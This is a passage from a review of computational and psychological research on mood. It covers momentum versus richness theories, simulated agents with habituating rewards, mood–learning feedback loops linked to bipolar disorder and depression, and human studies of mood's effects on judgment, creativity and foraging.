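Four orchards show where the theories differ. In each, the forager estimates richness as a running average of harvests with α = 0.2, and separately has a mood that follows the equations of Eldar and colleagues, with f = 1. In the changing orchards, richness has been rising or falling long enough for the gaps to settle.

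| Orchard | Latest harvest | Estimated richness | Momentum mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich and steady | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Rich but declining by 0.5 a visit | 8 | 10 | −1.25 |
| Poor and steady | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Poor but improving by 0.5 a visit | 4 | 2 | +1.25 |

If mood is an estimate of richness, the forager should feel equally good in both rich orchards. If mood tracks momentum, the forager should feel best in the poor orchard that is improving. Integrated advantage predicts the same ranking of orchards as momentum, as long as the forager's estimate of the average reward is out of date.

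The gambling experiments look like evidence against richness, because the players earned money without becoming happier. But they do not test for momentum, because the odds were on the screen and a lucky run did not help predict the next gamble. If players' moods rose after a lucky run anyway, they were responding to a trend that did not exist. Eldar and colleagues accept such errors as a drawback of having moods.

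Models without expectations are even harder to interpret. A fading sum of outcomes best fitted the ratings that Carrillo and colleagues collected. This sum is almost the same as a richness estimate with a short memory, and if people's expectations hardly change, it is also almost the same as a sum of surprises. If someone always expects to win half the time, for example, each surprise is the outcome minus 0.5, and the model's baseline absorbs the constant 0.5. The two theories fit such data equally well.

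Changing a reward that has been steady for some time is a better test of whether mood tracks richness or momentum. In 1942 the psychologist Leo Crespi trained rats to run along an alley for food and then cut the amount some of them received. These rats ran more slowly than rats that had always received the small amount. Just after the cut, an estimate of richness built up over many runs should still have been high, and on Niv and colleagues' theory it should have made the rats hurry. Their slowness fits a negative momentum better, although running speed is only an indirect sign of mood. Happiness also returns to its usual level after a lottery win, which favours momentum because the winner is still rich.

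Other findings fit either theory. Eldar and colleagues cite studies in which repeated good surprises made people and animals pursue rewards more vigorously, and they suggest that the surprises create a belief that more reward is available. That belief is about the level of reward, and a run of good surprises would raise estimates of both its level and its trend. Good moods also increase risk-taking in laboratory tasks and financial markets, which could equally reflect a belief that rewards are high or that they are rising.

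The distinction is also less clear if "rich" means rich compared with what the animal is used to. Suppose a forager moves from an orchard that yields 2 to one that yields 10, and keeps both a fast average (α = 0.2) and a slow one (α = 0.02). After five visits the fast average is 7.4 and the slow one 2.8, so the new orchard seems far better than normal. After 200 visits both are close to 10 and the contrast is gone. The difference between the two averages behaves like a trend signal, though each average estimates a level. A half-hour experiment may therefore be too short to tell the theories apart, because participants who are doing well will still be comparing the task with their lives outside it.

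An animal may well need to estimate both the level of reward and its trend. It can use the level to decide how hard to work, when to leave a tree and which risks to take, and the trend to decide how fast to revise its expectations. It can also use the trend to correct its estimate of the level. In the poor but improving orchard, the forager estimates a richness of 2 when the latest harvest was 4, so by Charnov's rule it will stay too long at each tree. The equations don't require a single number for both purposes, and the evidence that mood responds to change does not rule out a slower, separate estimate of how good life is.

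### Habituation and comparison in simulated agents

Getting used to good fortune seems to make people less happy for no benefit. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked whether it could help an agent learn. They gave simulated agents a subjective reward that differed from the food they actually collected:

subjective reward = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

Here r is the real reward and Q is the value the agent had already learned for that action in that place. The middle term produces habituation by making a reward count for less once the agent expects it. The last term compares the reward with a fixed aspiration level, ρ. The researchers searched for the weights and the aspiration level that maximized the real reward that agents collected.

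The agents lived on a grid of 49 squares with walls, poisonous squares, traps and one square of food. In one version, the food stayed in place for all 2,500 steps of an agent's life. In another, agents lived for 5,000 steps and the food moved to a different corner every 1,250 steps. The table gives the average real reward that the best agents of each type collected.

| Subjective reward | Food stays put | Food moves |
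|---|---|---|
| Real reward only | 1,322 | 840 |
| Habituation only | 1,447 | 1,483 |
| Comparison only | 2,097 | 2,669 |
| Habituation and comparison | 2,067 | 2,846 |

Habituation made little difference when the food stayed in place, but when the food moved, an agent that habituated collected considerably more than the standard agent. A lower subjective reward helps after such a change because the agent stops valuing the old location sooner. Suppose γ is 0.9, α is 0.1, and an agent has been sitting on the food for a long time. A standard agent receives 1 at every step and values the square at 10. When the food disappears, it receives 0, and the value falls by only 1% per step, so after 50 steps it still values the empty square at about 6. An agent with an aspiration level of 0.95 receives only 0.05 at every step while the food lasts and values the square at 0.5. When the food disappears,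 it receives −0.95, and the value drops below zero on the sixth step, so the agent now prefers anything it has not tried, which has a value of 0.

Comparison also helps an agent find food. Each empty square gives it a negative reward, so it moves on to squares it has not seen, while the standard agent wanders at random. But this gain has little to do with tracking change. Subtracting ρ from every reward lowers all long-run values by ρ/(1 − γ), so in a task with no end it is equivalent to leaving the rewards alone and starting the agent with higher value estimates for every square. Engineers have long used such optimistic starting values to encourage exploration, and Dubey and colleagues note that their standard agents lacked them. Standard agents that had them might have closed much of the gap.

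Neither the aspiration level nor habituation is a mood by the working list in the first section. The aspiration level is fixed in advance, so it does not depend on the agent's history. Habituation does, but separately for each action in each place, so a disappointment on one square does not change how the agent experiences another. The simulations support the narrower point that a reward signal measured against expectations can be more useful than an accurate one when the world changes.

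Dubey and colleagues also treat subjective reward as a rough stand-in for momentary happiness, and by that measure the best learners were moderately unhappy. An agent with an aspiration level of −0.1 was pleased with every empty square and would probably never have found the food. Agents with too high an aspiration level became so pessimistic about every square they visited that they learned poor routes. Agents that had to choose among many similar options stayed dissatisfied, and this did not help them collect more reward.

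## What happens when mood biases the learning that produces it?

In the momentum theory, good surprises raise mood, and a good mood makes the next reward seem larger. If that reward then counts as another good surprise, mood rises further. This loop should usually die out because expectations catch up with perceived rewards. If the mood bias f is strong enough, the loop may continue, and some researchers think this could help explain bipolar disorder.

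### A wheel of fortune between two games

Eldar and Niv (2015), in *Interaction between emotional state and learning underlies mood instability*, analysed the choices of 56 people who played three slot-machine games. Each game had three new machines, which paid 25 cents on 20%, 40% or 60% of plays, and the players had to learn by trial and error which paid best. Between the first and second games, a wheel of fortune spun for 42 seconds, rigged so that half of the players won $7 and half lost $7. On a scale from −5 to 5, the winners' mood then rose by 0.38 on average and the losers' fell by 0.97.

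At the end, the players chose between machines from different games that had paid equally often, without seeing the outcomes. They also filled in the Hypomanic Personality Scale, a questionnaire whose high scores are associated with unstable moods and a higher risk of bipolar disorder. Among the high scorers, those who had won the draw preferred the machines they had played after it, and those who had lost preferred the machines they had played before it. The draw did not bias the low scorers. The pattern appeared in both the 30 people who played outside a brain scanner and the 26 who played inside one, but it barely reached significance in each group (p = 0.05).

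The usable scans, from 25 people, fitted this result. The higher a winner's score, the more strongly the striatum responded to 25-cent rewards after the draw compared with before. Losers with higher scores had weaker responses. The brain's response to the machines appearing on the screen did not change in this way, which is evidence against a general effect of excitement or attention.

The draw also did not change the players' estimates of how often each machine paid, so they seem to have known the odds but valued the winnings differently. The groups were small, with about 14 people for each combination of high or low score and win or loss. Eldar and Niv also accept that mood may not be the cause, because an unexpected win could improve someone's mood and, independently, make later rewards seem larger.

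### When the loop settles and when it swings

The momentum equations show when such a loop is stable. Suppose the forager keeps visiting one tree that always yields r = 10, and let g be the gap between the harvest and its expectation, r − v. In the version that Eldar and colleagues published in 2016, mood averages the actual surprises, which here are just g. After each visit,

new m = (1 − α)m + αg

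new g = (1 − α)g − αf·m

The second line follows because the expectation moves by α(f·m + g), and the gap shrinks by the same amount. To see whether the swings die away, we can follow the combined size S = g² + f·m². When we square the two lines and add them, the terms containing m × g cancel, leaving

new S = ((1 − α)² + α²f) × S

The swings shrink if the bracketed term is below 1, which requires f < 2/α − 1. At α = 0.2 the limit is 9, so the loop is very hard to destabilise.

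In Eldar and Niv's 2015 model, mood averages the perceived surprises instead, and these include the bonus that mood itself has added:

new m = (1 − α)m + α(f·m + g)

The gap changes as before. The quantity to follow is now S = g² + f·m·g + f·m², which is always positive when f is below 4, and the same kind of algebra gives

new S = ((1 − α)² + αf) × S

Now the swings shrink only if f is below 2 − α, which is 1.8 when α = 0.2. The limit is much lower because a good mood partly renews itself.

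Suppose f is 2, the forager correctly expects 10 from the tree, and a lucky find elsewhere has raised its mood to 1. The table shows the forager's mood over the next 52 visits.

| Visit | Mood fed by actual surprises | Mood fed by perceived surprises |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 1.53 |
| 20 | 0.03 | −2.09 |
| 36 | 0.00 | 2.86 |
| 52 | 0.00 | −3.92 |

In the right-hand column, the first harvest of 10 seems like 12 to the forager. Its expectation climbs to 12.3 by the eighth visit, when its mood is already falling because the harvests no longer exceed what it expects, even with the bonus. Its mood then turns negative and makes each harvest seem smaller, so its expectation sinks to 6.8 by visit 24. After that, ordinary harvests exceed its expectation again. Each swing is about 37% larger than the one before, although the tree yields 10 pieces of fruit every time.

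In the equations, the swings grow forever. Eldar and Niv kept mood between −1 and 1, so in their simulations it settled into a repeating cycle. They wrote the bias as a multiplier, where 1 means that mood has no effect on rewards, and for a reward of 10 they found cycles when the multiplier was about 1.2 or higher. In both versions, a forager that starts with a neutral mood and correct expectations begins to swing only after a surprise. Eldar and Niv note that this agrees with observational studies of bipolar patients.

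The balance between the two learning rates matters too. If the forager's mood still updates at 0.2 but its expectations update at only 0.05, the limit for perceived surprises falls from 1.8 to

1 + 0.05/0.2 − 0.05 = 1.2

Slow learning about the world therefore makes the loop easier to destabilise, because the expectations that should end a good mood take longer to rise.

The wheel-of-fortune study cannot show which version is right, or whether anyone's mood cycles this way, because it had only one large surprise. Eldar and Niv say a proper test would need a series of them.

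### A serotonin drug and the effect of good moods

*A mechanistic account of serotonin's impact on mood* (Michely, Eldar and colleagues, 2020) used similar draws to study how antidepressants work. For a week, 64 healthy volunteers took either a placebo or 20 mg a day of citalopram, a selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor (SSRI), the most widely used class of antidepressants. On the first and last days, they learned which pictures paid out, some before a wheel-of-fortune draw and some after it. Each volunteer won one draw and lost the other, with £7 to £9 at stake each time.

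When volunteers later chose between pictures that had paid equally often, they preferred those they had learned about in the better mood. This held across the whole sample, whereas the earlier study found it only among people with unstable moods. Citalopram enlarged the preference after a win (p = 0.021) but not after a loss (p = 0.72). It did not make people happier in general, change how much the draw affected their mood, or alter their learning rates.

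Michely and colleagues think antidepressants may usually take weeks to work because they increase the influence of good moods on learning. If so, a good day would raise the perceived value of what happens next, which would improve mood a little further, and the gains would build up. The same effect could explain why antidepressants sometimes trigger mania in people with bipolar disorder.

The evidence for the build-up itself is weak. By the final block of choices, the lingering effect of the draw on mood was more positive in the citalopram group than in the placebo group (p = 0.020). But this delayed difference was not significantly larger than the immediate one, and Michely and colleagues advise caution. They tested healthy people for a week, which is too short for the drug to reliably affect depression.

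Another of their results fits the loop poorly. Some pictures from an earlier session reappeared before or after the last draw, with no sign of whether they paid out. People came to prefer the pictures that had reappeared after the draw, whether they had won or lost. Michely and colleagues suggest that the excitement of the draw might be responsible. If so, some effects of such a draw don't depend on whether the mood is good or bad.

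### Mood and the weighing of gains and losses

Mood may also affect choices directly, rather than through learning. In the momentum equations, being cheerful doesn't make a forager value an unvisited tree more highly. According to *Neuro-computational account of how mood fluctuations arise and affect decision making* (Vinckier, Rigoux and colleagues, 2018), a cheerful forager would be more willing to go and look.

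They alternated two unrelated tasks. In the first, people answered quiz questions, and the experimenters arranged runs of mostly right or mostly wrong answers to move their mood. In the second, people decided whether to accept a challenge to squeeze a handle with just the right force, with money to win or lose. The appeal of the challenge depended on the chance of success, p, and on separate weights for gains and losses:

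appeal = p × (gain weight) × gain − (1 − p) × (loss weight) × loss

Suppose the forager can climb out on a thin branch, with an even chance of 4 figs and of a fall that costs it 4. If both weights are 1, the climb is worth nothing on average. If a good mood raises the gain weight to 1.1 and lowers the loss weight to 0.9, the climb is worth

0.5 × 1.1 × 4 − 0.5 × 0.9 × 4 = 0.4

and the forager goes. If a bad mood shifts the weights the other way, the climb is worth −0.4 and it stays on the ground.

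Brain scans of 23 people linked the two weights to different areas. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which responds to valuable things, was more active before a choice when mood should have been good, and this activity went with a larger weight on gains. The anterior insula, which responds to pain and other unpleasant events, was more active when mood should have been bad, and this activity went with a larger weight on losses. *Intracerebral mechanisms explaining the impact of incidental feedback on mood state* (2022) reports the same pattern in recordings from electrodes inside the brains of 30 people.

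Mood had a small effect on behaviour. People accepted the challenge about 4% more often at the highest estimated mood than at the lowest. The difference rose to about 15% when the stakes and difficulty did not clearly favour accepting or declining.

### Why mood ratings alone cannot reveal the loop

Vinckier and colleagues also fitted models of mood to people's ratings, and the best-fitting one included the loop, in which people in a good mood took the quiz results as better than they were. But they had asked for a mood rating on only about one trial in three and filled the gaps by drawing straight lines between ratings. Carrillo and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, later simulated this procedure and found that it favours complicated models, including the one Vinckier and colleagues had selected, even when a much simpler model produced the data. The results on brain activity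 are safer, because they held up when the mood model used only the actual ratings.

Carrillo and colleagues collected a rating on every trial in their own experiments, and a model with the loop again fitted best. Yet the estimated mood bias averaged about zero across participants, and an individual's estimate in one session did not reliably predict the estimate two weeks later. A little algebra suggests why the bias is so hard to measure. If mood decays by the forgetting factor λ and each outcome has weight w, then, leaving out the baseline,

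new m = λm + w × (outcome + f·m) = (λ + w·f)m + w × outcome

A mood that makes each new outcome seem better than it is produces almost the same ratings as a mood that fades more slowly. To tell them apart, researchers need people's choices, as in the wheel-of-fortune studies, or some other measure of how large a reward seemed.

### Perceived reward or learning rate?

Mood might instead change the learning rate α, which would have a different long-run effect. A machine that pays 25 cents on 40% of plays is worth 10 cents a play. If a good mood makes each win seem like 30 cents, the player's estimate will settle at 12 cents. Doubling α would make the estimate move faster and fluctuate more, but it would still centre on 10 cents.

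The wheel-of-fortune studies suggest that mood changes perceived reward rather than the speed of learning. Faster learning could have raised the value of the newer machines only if players were still learning about them, and it should then also have changed their estimates of the odds. Those estimates stayed the same. In Michely and colleagues' experiment, mood altered the perceived reward in the best of the models they compared. *Value-based decision-making between affective and non-affective memories* (2024) describes two further studies in which winning or losing a draw changed people's mood but not how often they picked the better option while learning. However, their preferences differed one or two days later.

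There is some evidence that mood does affect the learning rate, α. *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* followed the same people over several days. In one of two tasks, people learned less from losses when they were happier and more when they were stressed, but the other task showed neither pattern. Sadness did not impair learning in *What is in the feedback* (2015), an experiment that induced happy, sad or neutral moods before a learning task. So mood may have some influence on α for bad outcomes, but its effect on how large rewards seem is better supported, and even that evidence comes from a few studies with modest samples.

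### Bipolar disorder as a strong loop

In bipolar disorder, people have episodes of depression and of mania or hypomania (a milder form of mania), often lasting weeks or months. The loop with perceived surprises produces similar mood swings if f is above its limit. Eldar and colleagues suggest that an early surprise starts the cycle and that inflated or deflated expectations then reverse the mood. Anything that strengthens the bias or slows learning about the world would make a person more vulnerable to these swings.

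The time scale is a difficulty. Near the limit, one full cycle takes about 2π/α updates, or 31 when α is 0.2. If mood and expectations updated once a day, a cycle of 100 days would need an α of about 0.06. That is possible, but moods in gambling tasks fade within a few trials, and nobody knows whether the slower process exists. Shorter swings may be more relevant than they look. *Neural signatures of risk-taking adaptions across health, bipolar disorder, and lithium treatment* (2025) notes that patients' moods vary considerably from day to day even when they are not ill enough to be in an episode.

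Moningka and Mason (2024), in *Misperceiving Momentum*, tested the loop in 21 people with bipolar disorder who were between episodes and 21 people without the disorder. While in a scanner, participants bet on a roulette wheel with the odds shown on the screen. The researchers calculated the surprise an unbiased person should feel after each spin, and the extra surprise a strong mood bias should add. Activity in the ventral striatum tracked the extra surprise in the patients but not in the comparison group.

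The evidence for that difference is weak, because the two groups did not differ significantly in a direct comparison, even on a one-sided test (p = 0.075). The task involved no learning, so the researchers could not estimate each person's bias from behaviour and instead used the average for high scorers in Eldar and Niv's study. Most of the patients were also taking medication. Moningka and Mason had predicted a stronger connection between the striatum and the anterior insula in patients, but they found a weaker one. The study is consistent with a strong loop in bipolar disorder, but it does not show that the loop causes the episodes.

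### Depression as a weaker response to reward

Many people with depression have anhedonia, a reduced ability to feel pleasure. Eldar and colleagues cite *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning* (2013) as evidence that anhedonia involves undervaluing rewards rather than learning slowly. For that paper, Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues reanalysed 392 test sessions from six earlier datasets.

Participants briefly saw a cartoon face and judged whether its mouth was long or short. Correct answers earned money 75% of the time for one mouth and 30% of the time for the other, so people who were unsure did better to guess the one rewarded more often. If a reward of 1 feels like 0.5 to someone, the value they learn for that answer settles at 0.375 instead of 0.75, however long they practise. Someone who only learns more slowly still reaches 0.75, but takes longer.

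Depression and anhedonia reduced sensitivity to reward more than they reduced the learning rate. A low dose of pramipexole, which probably weakens bursts of dopamine, reduced the learning rate more than sensitivity to reward. People who had recovered from depression did not differ from others, and neither did 19 people with bipolar disorder who were between episodes. The reduced sensitivity therefore seems to accompany the depressed state, as we would expect if low mood makes rewards seem smaller. But the comparison was between different people, not the same patients as they recovered.

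Other studies have found different results. In *Reinforcement Learning Disruptions in Individuals With Depression and Sensitivity to Symptom Change* (2021), depressed participants with more severe anhedonia learned more slowly and were, if anything, more sensitive to outcomes. *Anhedonic Traits Do Not Impair Performance in a 3-Arm Bandit Task* (2026) found that people with anhedonic traits learned normally. It also quotes a meta-analysis by Pike and Robinson in which people with mood and anxiety disorders had learning rates close to those of other people, 0.11 standard deviations higher for punishments and 0.02 lower for rewards.

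### Depression as skewed learning

Another account starts from the idea that depressed people learn more from bad news than from good. Botvinick, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Depression as a disorder of distributional coding*, build on a proposal by Daniel Bennett and Yael Niv that good and bad surprises have separate learning rates, α⁺ and α⁻. Suppose a tree yields 10 pieces of fruit half the time and nothing otherwise. The forager's expectation v stops drifting when its upward and downward steps balance:

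α⁺ × (10 − v) = α⁻ × v

so v = 10 × α⁺ / (α⁺ + α⁻). With α⁺ = 0.1 and α⁻ = 0.3, the forager expects 2.5, although the tree yields 5 on average.

Botvinick and colleagues connect this with evidence that dopamine neurons differ in how optimistic they are. Some respond more steeply to good surprises and others to bad ones, so together they represent a range of possible rewards and not just the average. Suppose three groups of neurons expect 7.5, 5 and 2.5 from the tree. If the optimistic group falls silent, the average expectation drops from 5 to 3.75. In rodents, long-lasting mild stress silences some dopamine neurons, but Botvinick and colleagues say the most speculative part of their theory is the assumption that these are mainly the optimistic ones.

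Unlike Huys and colleagues, they also see little evidence that depressed people enjoy immediate rewards less. In their theory, a depressed person may enjoy a fig as much as anyone but expects to find few figs.

Eldar and colleagues propose the opposite imbalance, in which a person learns too little from bad outcomes, becomes too optimistic, is repeatedly disappointed, and ends up in a low mood. The two theories differ because Botvinick and colleagues identify low mood with low expectations, while Eldar and colleagues identify it with bad surprises. The happiness equation of Rutledge and colleagues includes both expectations and surprises. The table applies it to the same tree, with the invented weights from earlier (0.2 for expected value and 0.5 for surprise).

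| Forager | Expects | Average surprise | Average happiness per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns more from bad news | 2.5 | +2.5 | 1.75 |
| Learns equally from both | 5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Learns more from good news | 7.5 | −2.5 | 0.25 |

Botvinick and colleagues cite the equation as support because higher expectations raise happiness in it. But surprises have more weight in it, so the pessimist is happiest.

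Their theory could still hold despite this if the pessimist stops visiting the tree. Like the unlucky forager that gave up after three failures, it then has low expectations and no pleasant surprises to offset them. Depressed people do tend to avoid risks, and Botvinick and colleagues think this avoidance helps sustain depression. If so, behavioural activation, a therapy that tries to increase patients' contact with rewarding experiences, might help because each activity that goes better than expected would improve the patient's mood and correct the expectation behind the avoidance.

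## How does mood change human exploration, flexibility and depth of thought?

In the learning experiments, a better mood made rewards seem larger and made people slightly more willing to accept a challenge. Psychologists have claimed broader effects since the 1980s, but some of the best-known results disappeared when other researchers tested larger samples, and the effects that survive are small and depend on the situation. According to these psychologists, happy people think broadly, switch easily between tasks and try new things, while sad people work carefully and notice details. We should expect effects like these if mood adjusts the whole mind at once.

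### Mood as information

Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore proposed that people treat their mood as evidence. Someone in a good mood who is asked how satisfied they are with their life takes the good feeling as a sign that life is going well. The main rival explanation was that a sad mood brings sad memories to mind, and people rate their lives lower because they judge by those memories.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about people who can blame their mood on something irrelevant. If sad memories lower their answers, this should still happen, but if people use their mood as evidence, they should disregard it. Schwarz and Clore tested this in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983), where 61 students sat in a small, dark, soundproofed room and wrote a vivid description of a happy or sad event in their lives. The experimenters told some students that the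 room tended to make people tense and depressed, others that it made people elated, and the rest nothing.

In *Mood as Information*, Schwarz and Clore (2003) recall that the sad students who could blame the room for their sadness largely ignored it when rating their lives, while those who thought the room should have cheered them up gave their sadness extra weight. The happy students' beliefs about the room made little difference, perhaps because people look for the cause of a bad mood more often than that of a good one.

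We can write this idea in the same form as the mood bias from the learning experiments:

judgment = what the person knows + f·m

Suppose someone's life deserves 7 out of 10 and their mood is −2. With f = 1, they rate their life 5. Once they attribute their mood to the room, f drops to 0 for this judgment and they rate it 7. Knowing the cause of a mood should not change settings such as α or β in this way, just as caffeine keeps people awake even when they know they have drunk it. So telling people the cause of their mood is a useful test of whether the mood acts as a setting or as evidence for a belief.

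The same mood can also lead to opposite judgments. The psychologist Leonard Martin and his colleagues asked people how well a sad story had made them sad, and those who felt happy concluded that it had failed. Schwarz and Clore reply that a happy feeling still counts as evidence that the story was enjoyable, which makes it a poor sad story.

### Rain, sunshine and life satisfaction

In the second experiment of a 1983 study, a caller telephoned 84 people on sunny or rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. The sunny days were the first two of spring after a long grey period. People reported being more satisfied on sunny days, but only if the caller had not mentioned the weather first.

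This became one of the most famous findings in social psychology. But Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, points out that the difference was 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, larger than the gap of about 1.5 between recently married and recently widowed people. The study also split its 84 people among six conditions, with about 14 in each. Feddersen and colleagues matched weather records to 90,000 answers from an Australian survey and found an effect close to zero. Lucas and Lawless found no effect among a million Americans, even on days that were unusually sunny or cloudy for the season.

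Schwarz objected that the 1983 experiment was about misattributed mood and that these surveys never measured mood. This is a fair point, because weather that barely changes people's moods cannot be used to test how mood affects their judgments. Simonsohn agrees that the failures do not refute the theory.

Yap and colleagues' nine experiments, published in 2017, are more relevant because they tested the effect of mood itself, with larger samples than the original. Mood had at most small and inconsistent effects on life satisfaction. People know a great deal about their own lives, so a passing mood may have little influence on how they rate them. Mood may matter more when other evidence is evenly balanced, as it did in Vinckier and colleagues' experiment.

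### General knowledge and detail

Mood might also change how deeply people think. Herbert Bless and colleagues argued that happy people rely on general knowledge, while sad people rely on the details in front of them. In experiments published in 1996, participants listened to a story about a familiar activity, such as eating out, and later picked out the sentences they had heard. Happy participants were more likely to say they had heard about typical actions, whether or not the story had included them.

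One explanation for happy people's reliance on general knowledge was that a good mood uses up mental capacity or makes people lazy. To test this, Bless and colleagues gave participants a second task to do while they listened, and happy participants did better on it. Relying on general knowledge seems to have left them spare capacity. *Affective Ingredients*, a review of how feelings alter thought, cites this work as evidence against the reduced-capacity explanation.

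A common interpretation is that a good mood indicates a safe situation in which routines will work, and a bad mood indicates a problem that needs closer attention. The fruit forager can go straight to the trees that usually bear fruit in a good season, but should inspect each tree in a bad one.

Other experiments found the reverse pattern. To explain it, Jeffrey Huntsinger, Linda Isbell and Clore proposed in *The affective control of thought* (2014) that a good mood is a "go" signal for whatever way of thinking is already dominant, and a bad mood is a "stop" signal. *Affect-as-information about processing styles* describes mood as conferring value on the dominant inclination. The predicted effect of a mood therefore depends on what the person was already inclined to do.

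| Dominant way of thinking | In a good mood | In a bad mood |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Keeps to general knowledge | Turns to details |
| Details | Keeps to details | Turns to general knowledge |

*Positive Emotions*, a textbook chapter, reproduces results from a 2012 experiment by Matthew Hunsinger with Isbell and Clore. Participants formed an impression of a librarian or a salesperson from the person's occupation and a description of their behaviour. In the ordinary condition, happy participants rated the librarian and the salesperson about 3.5 points apart, in line with the stereotypes, while sad participants did not follow the stereotypes. When an unexpected smell drew attention to the surroundings, the pattern switched, and sad participants followed the stereotypes.

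This account explains more results than a fixed link between happiness and general knowledge, but researchers can use it to explain either pattern unless they establish which way of thinking is dominant before they see the results. The 2012 experiment is better evidence than reinterpretations of older findings because it manipulates the situation.

### Are sad people more accurate?

If sad people attend more closely to the evidence, they might also judge it more accurately. In 1979, Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson reported that depressed students were better than others at judging how much control they had over a light. Students chose whether to press a button and saw whether the light came on. Their actual control is

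control = P(light, if they press) − P(light, if they don't)

If a light comes on 75% of the time whether or not students press a button, they have no control over it, however often it lights up after a press. Students who were not depressed tended to believe they had some control over such lights. The result became known as depressive realism, or "sadder but wiser".

Amelia Dev and colleagues repeated the task in 2022 with about 250 online workers and 134 students. They found no sign that people with more depressive symptoms judged their control more accurately. Depressive symptoms did not predict overconfidence either. Neuroscience News covered the paper, "Sadder ≠ Wiser", in *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*.

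Alloy objected that the team had repeated only the second of the four original experiments, which had the weakest findings, and that depressive realism appears only under certain conditions. That may be so, but the general claim that depressed people see the world more accurately no longer has good support, and Alloy also rejects it as too broad.

### Switching and distraction

A good mood might make people more flexible but also more distractible. *How Positive Affect Modulates Cognitive Control* (Dreisbach and Goschke, 2004) tested both effects with one task. Students saw two letters or two digits in different colours and had to respond to one colour and ignore the other, for example respond to red and ignore blue. After 40 trials the rule changed in one of two ways.

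- Students now had to respond to a new colour, yellow, and ignore red. Anyone who stuck to the old rule would find red hard to ignore.
- Students now had to respond to blue and ignore yellow. Anyone drawn to new things would find yellow hard to ignore.

Before each trial, sixteen students saw a pleasant picture for a quarter of a second and sixteen saw a neutral one. With neutral pictures, both changes slowed students when the two letters or digits called for different keys. Pleasant pictures almost eliminated the slowing after the first change but increased it after the second. Students who saw pleasant pictures abandoned the old rule more easily but were more distracted by something new.

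Pleasant pictures are also more arousing than neutral ones, so Dreisbach and Goschke showed 17 other students unpleasant pictures that were about as arousing as the pleasant ones. These students performed like the neutral group, which suggests that pleasantness rather than arousal caused the difference. However, the groups were small, and the unpleasant pictures were used in a separate experiment.

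Dreisbach and Goschke attribute the result to a global parameter, the threshold that new information must exceed to enter working memory. They cite Dörner for the idea that affect regulates such parameters, and this threshold closely resembles the selection threshold in his Psi theory. Suppose a forager picking figs glimpses what looks like an unfamiliar red fruit, which attracts its attention with a strength of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.6 it keeps picking figs, and at 0.4 it goes to look. A low threshold helps if the fruit is edible but wastes time if it turns out to be a leaf.

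Pleasant pictures made the students do better after one change and worse after the other, as we would expect from a preference for whatever is new. A lower β would have made their choices more random, so they should have done worse after both changes.

The result also fits poorly with the idea that good feelings act as a "go" signal. After 40 trials of responding to red, the dominant inclination should be to respond to red, and a good feeling should strengthen it. Huntsinger, Isbell and Clore could reply that the dominant inclination was to notice new colours, but nothing in the task establishes this beforehand.

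The finding may not extend to moods. The pictures did not change how the students rated their mood, and Dreisbach and Goschke had not expected them to. The pictures caused brief reactions, which may work differently from a good mood that lasts all morning. When a pleasant feeling includes a strong urge to obtain something, people instead become more persistent and less distractible.

Research on proactive control, or preparing for an event before it arrives, is similarly mixed. Hefer and Dreisbach (2018), in *The volatile nature of positive affect effects*, note growing evidence that positive affect reduces such preparation, but also several conflicting results. They found that positive affect and time spent on the task had opposite effects, so results may depend on when in a session researchers measure preparation.

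### Mood and creativity

Creativity tests give a broader view of flexibility. *A meta-analysis of 25 years of mood-creativity research* (Baas, De Dreu and Nijstad, 2008) combined 102 effect sizes and found that people in a positive mood were more creative than people in a neutral one. The effect was small (r = 0.15). A random person in a positive mood would be more creative than a random person in a neutral mood about 58% of the time. Negative moods did not differ reliably from neutral ones (r = −0.03), and the correlation was also close to zero when positive and negative moods were compared directly (r = 0.04).

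Arousal seems to matter as well as valence. Happiness, which is both pleasant and activating, increased creativity most, while relaxation did little. *Hedonic tone and activation in the mood-creativity link* (2008) explains this with two routes to creative ideas. Activating pleasant moods help people jump between kinds of idea, and activating unpleasant moods, such as anger, help them persist with one kind until they find something original. Moods that aren't activating, such as sadness and calm, have neither effect.

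Fear is a problem for this model. It is unpleasant and activating, so it should help people persist, but in the meta-analysis fear and anxiety went with less creativity, especially on measures of flexibility. So it also seems to matter whether a mood motivates people to approach something or avoid it.

### When to leave a berry bush

Creativity tests measure how people search through ideas, while *The exploration-exploitation trade-off in a foraging task* (van Dooren, de Kleijn and colleagues, 2021) studied how they search for food in a computer game. Participants had five minutes to collect as many berries as they could from nine hidden bushes, each holding 40 berries, and could leave a bush whenever they liked. After one round, 57 people listened to exciting music and wrote about an exciting event for ten minutes, and 60 people did the same with sad music and a sad event. Then everyone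 played again.

The researchers compared each person's leaving times with the optimal times given by Charnov's marginal value theorem. They had expected people in a good mood to explore more and so leave earlier.

Arousal and valence had opposite effects. People whose arousal rose more between rounds shifted towards leaving early (a standardised coefficient of 0.24), and people whose mood became more pleasant shifted towards staying late (0.33). Together, changes in arousal and valence accounted for about 9% of the variation in how leaving times changed. Mood ratings in either round did not predict when people left in that round. Even after the mood induction, most people in the sad group rated their mood in the pleasant half of the scale. The result needs replicating before anyone relies on it heavily.

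This is still hard to reconcile with the idea that a good mood is a high estimate of how rich the surroundings are, because a forager with a high estimate should leave sooner. In the orchard where the average was 4.8 pieces of fruit a minute, the forager did best to leave after three minutes, because a fourth minute would have brought only 4 pieces. If it overestimates the average at 6.5, it leaves after two minutes. Leaving sooner does fit the effect of arousal.

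The effect of pleasantness fits a mood bias better. If a good mood makes the fruit seem a quarter more plentiful, the fourth minute seems to bring 5 pieces, more than the average of 4.8, so the forager stays. This works only while the forager relies on an average it estimated before its mood improved.

Neither effect looks like a change in β, which should make leaving times more erratic without making them earlier or later on average.

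### Housework on good days

Everyday choices also trade immediate pleasure against later benefits. *Hedonism and the choice of everyday activities* (Taquet, Quoidbach and colleagues, 2016) used a phone app to ask people at random times how they felt, from 0 to 100, and which of 25 activities they were doing. The main analysis covered 28,212 people who had answered at least two questionnaires within 12 hours.

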